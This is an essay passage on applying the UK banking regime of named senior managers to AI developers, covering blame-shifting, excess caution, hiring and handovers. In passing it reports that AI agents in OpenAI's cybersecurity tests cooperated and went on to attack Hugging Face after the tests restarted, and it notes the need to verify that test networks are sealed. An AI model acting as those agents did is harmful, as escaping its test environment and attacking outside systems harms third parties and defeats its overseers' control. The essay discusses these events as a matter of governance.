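If a company names someone who lacks the power to prevent a failure, it may only have chosen whom to blame. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that in an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. The pilots are easy to blame even though years of flying with automation had given them little practice for that moment.

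An engineer on call at an AI developer could be in a similar position. OpenAI's 30-minute rule gives her useful authority to pause dangerous work. But if she wrongly dismisses an alarm at 4 a.m., the company can blame her instead of the executive who assigned only one person to the shift.

The British regime reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. It names only senior people, who usually control budgets and staff, and requires only reasonable steps from them. The PRA censured Wyelands but didn't fine it, because the bank was winding down and short of funds, according to Linklaters' *New SMCR fine*. Hunter still had to pay a fine. He was not powerless, though, since at various times he had carried out some or all of the duties of the chief executive, the chief risk officer and the head of finance.

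Abarca's case is harder because TSB's supplier used other companies with which the bank had no contract, and Linklaters notes that this may have limited how well the bank could see the risks. A manager in that position can honestly not know about a problem. But Linklaters describes the case as mainly about internal reporting and checking other people's assurances, both of which Abarca could influence. The same standard would be fair for whoever is responsible for Anthropic's test environments. That person couldn't inspect every machine at a supplier, but could refuse to accept an assurance that the network is sealed until somebody had tested it.

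Rosenbacke and colleagues say the purpose of naming someone is to stop decisions from disappearing into committees, not to hold one person responsible for the failure of a whole institution. After a serious failure, they would have reviewers examine both the decision and the conditions in which the person made it. A company could also list powers next to duties in each statement of responsibilities. This would show, before anything went wrong, whether an executive answers for dangerous-capability tests but has no say over the launch date.

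### Excessive caution

Personal liability can also make people too careful. About half the firms in the PRA's survey reported more risk aversion in the industry, and some attributed this partly to uncertainty about what they needed to document. The effect on decision-making seems to have been limited, because 93% of firms thought people were still making decisions at the right level of seniority.

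Naming a responsible person may make the job harder to fill. Several firms told the UK government that individual accountability puts off candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. They were arguing for lighter rules, and 83% of firms in the PRA's survey hadn't found any senior role hard to fill because of the regime. Still, the problem could be worse for AI developers, since most of the leading ones are American and compete fiercely for staff. If good candidates refuse to take responsibility for a risk, the job may go to someone who doesn't understand that risk.

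Some extra caution would be welcome at an AI developer. An executive who delays a launch for another week of testing may be doing what the public would want. But she could also protect herself by collecting signatures, refusing harmless customers or not asking what the testers found. Not asking is the most dangerous of these, and fear of blame makes it more tempting.

The usual reply is that reviewers should judge a decision on what the person knew at the time, not on how it turned out. Rosenbacke and colleagues would check whether the person answered warnings in writing, disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and left critics alone. For OpenAI's decision to restart its cybersecurity tests on July 7, a reviewer would ask what the person who approved it knew about the agents' cooperation. If responders had investigated properly but wrongly assured that person that the agents could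 no longer communicate, approving the restart might have been reasonable, even though the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. If the person never asked about the agents' cooperation, the decision was bad whether or not an attack followed.

This standard has to include what someone should have found out, or it will reward executives for staying ignorant. It also depends on records made before the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that if staff log an objection afterwards, the record shows that somebody heard it but not that it could have changed anything. Reviewers who know that a decision ended in disaster will also find it hard to ignore the outcome, so a company could give the file to someone who doesn't know it, and also review some decisions that turned out well.

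### How far the banking evidence applies to AI

Bank regulators can often check a manager's work against a number. Hunter's bank broke limits on its exposure to one borrower or group of connected borrowers. AI developers have few limits that clear. Anthropic and METR, for example, struggled to establish whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's progress. An executive responsible for that risk could take many reasonable steps and still not know whether the company had crossed the threshold. A regulator would find it just as hard to prove that the steps were unreasonable.

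Work at AI developers also changes faster. British regulators have up to three months to decide on a senior manager's application, and the government wants to cut this to two. A new head of safety could spend most of the time between two major releases waiting for approval. Banks already complain about having to update statements of responsibilities for temporary changes in reporting lines. An AI developer that dissolves and merges teams would have to update them constantly or let them go out of date. Notifying a regulator on the day of an appointment would suit these companies better than waiting for approval.

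Compulsory references might do harm in AI. The PRA found that banks were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment on their record. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a hostile reference from one of them could end the career of a researcher who had objected to a launch.

The improvement in handovers seems more likely to carry over to AI developers, because it doesn't depend on measuring risk. When a manager leaves, the company has to identify that person's duties and reassign each one. OpenAI could have published a list of who took over each duty when it split up its Preparedness team.

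Bank managers also know that a supervisor will ask about their responsibilities. No supervisor with the same powers oversees AI developers, so naming a responsible person may change conduct much less there than it did at the banks. British regulators are extending the practice of naming someone to companies that use AI. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) notes the FCA's interest in how senior managers can meet their duties as their firms adopt it. A British bank that relies on an AI model may therefore have to say which of its executives is responsible for that use, even if the model's developer has never named the person who approved its release.
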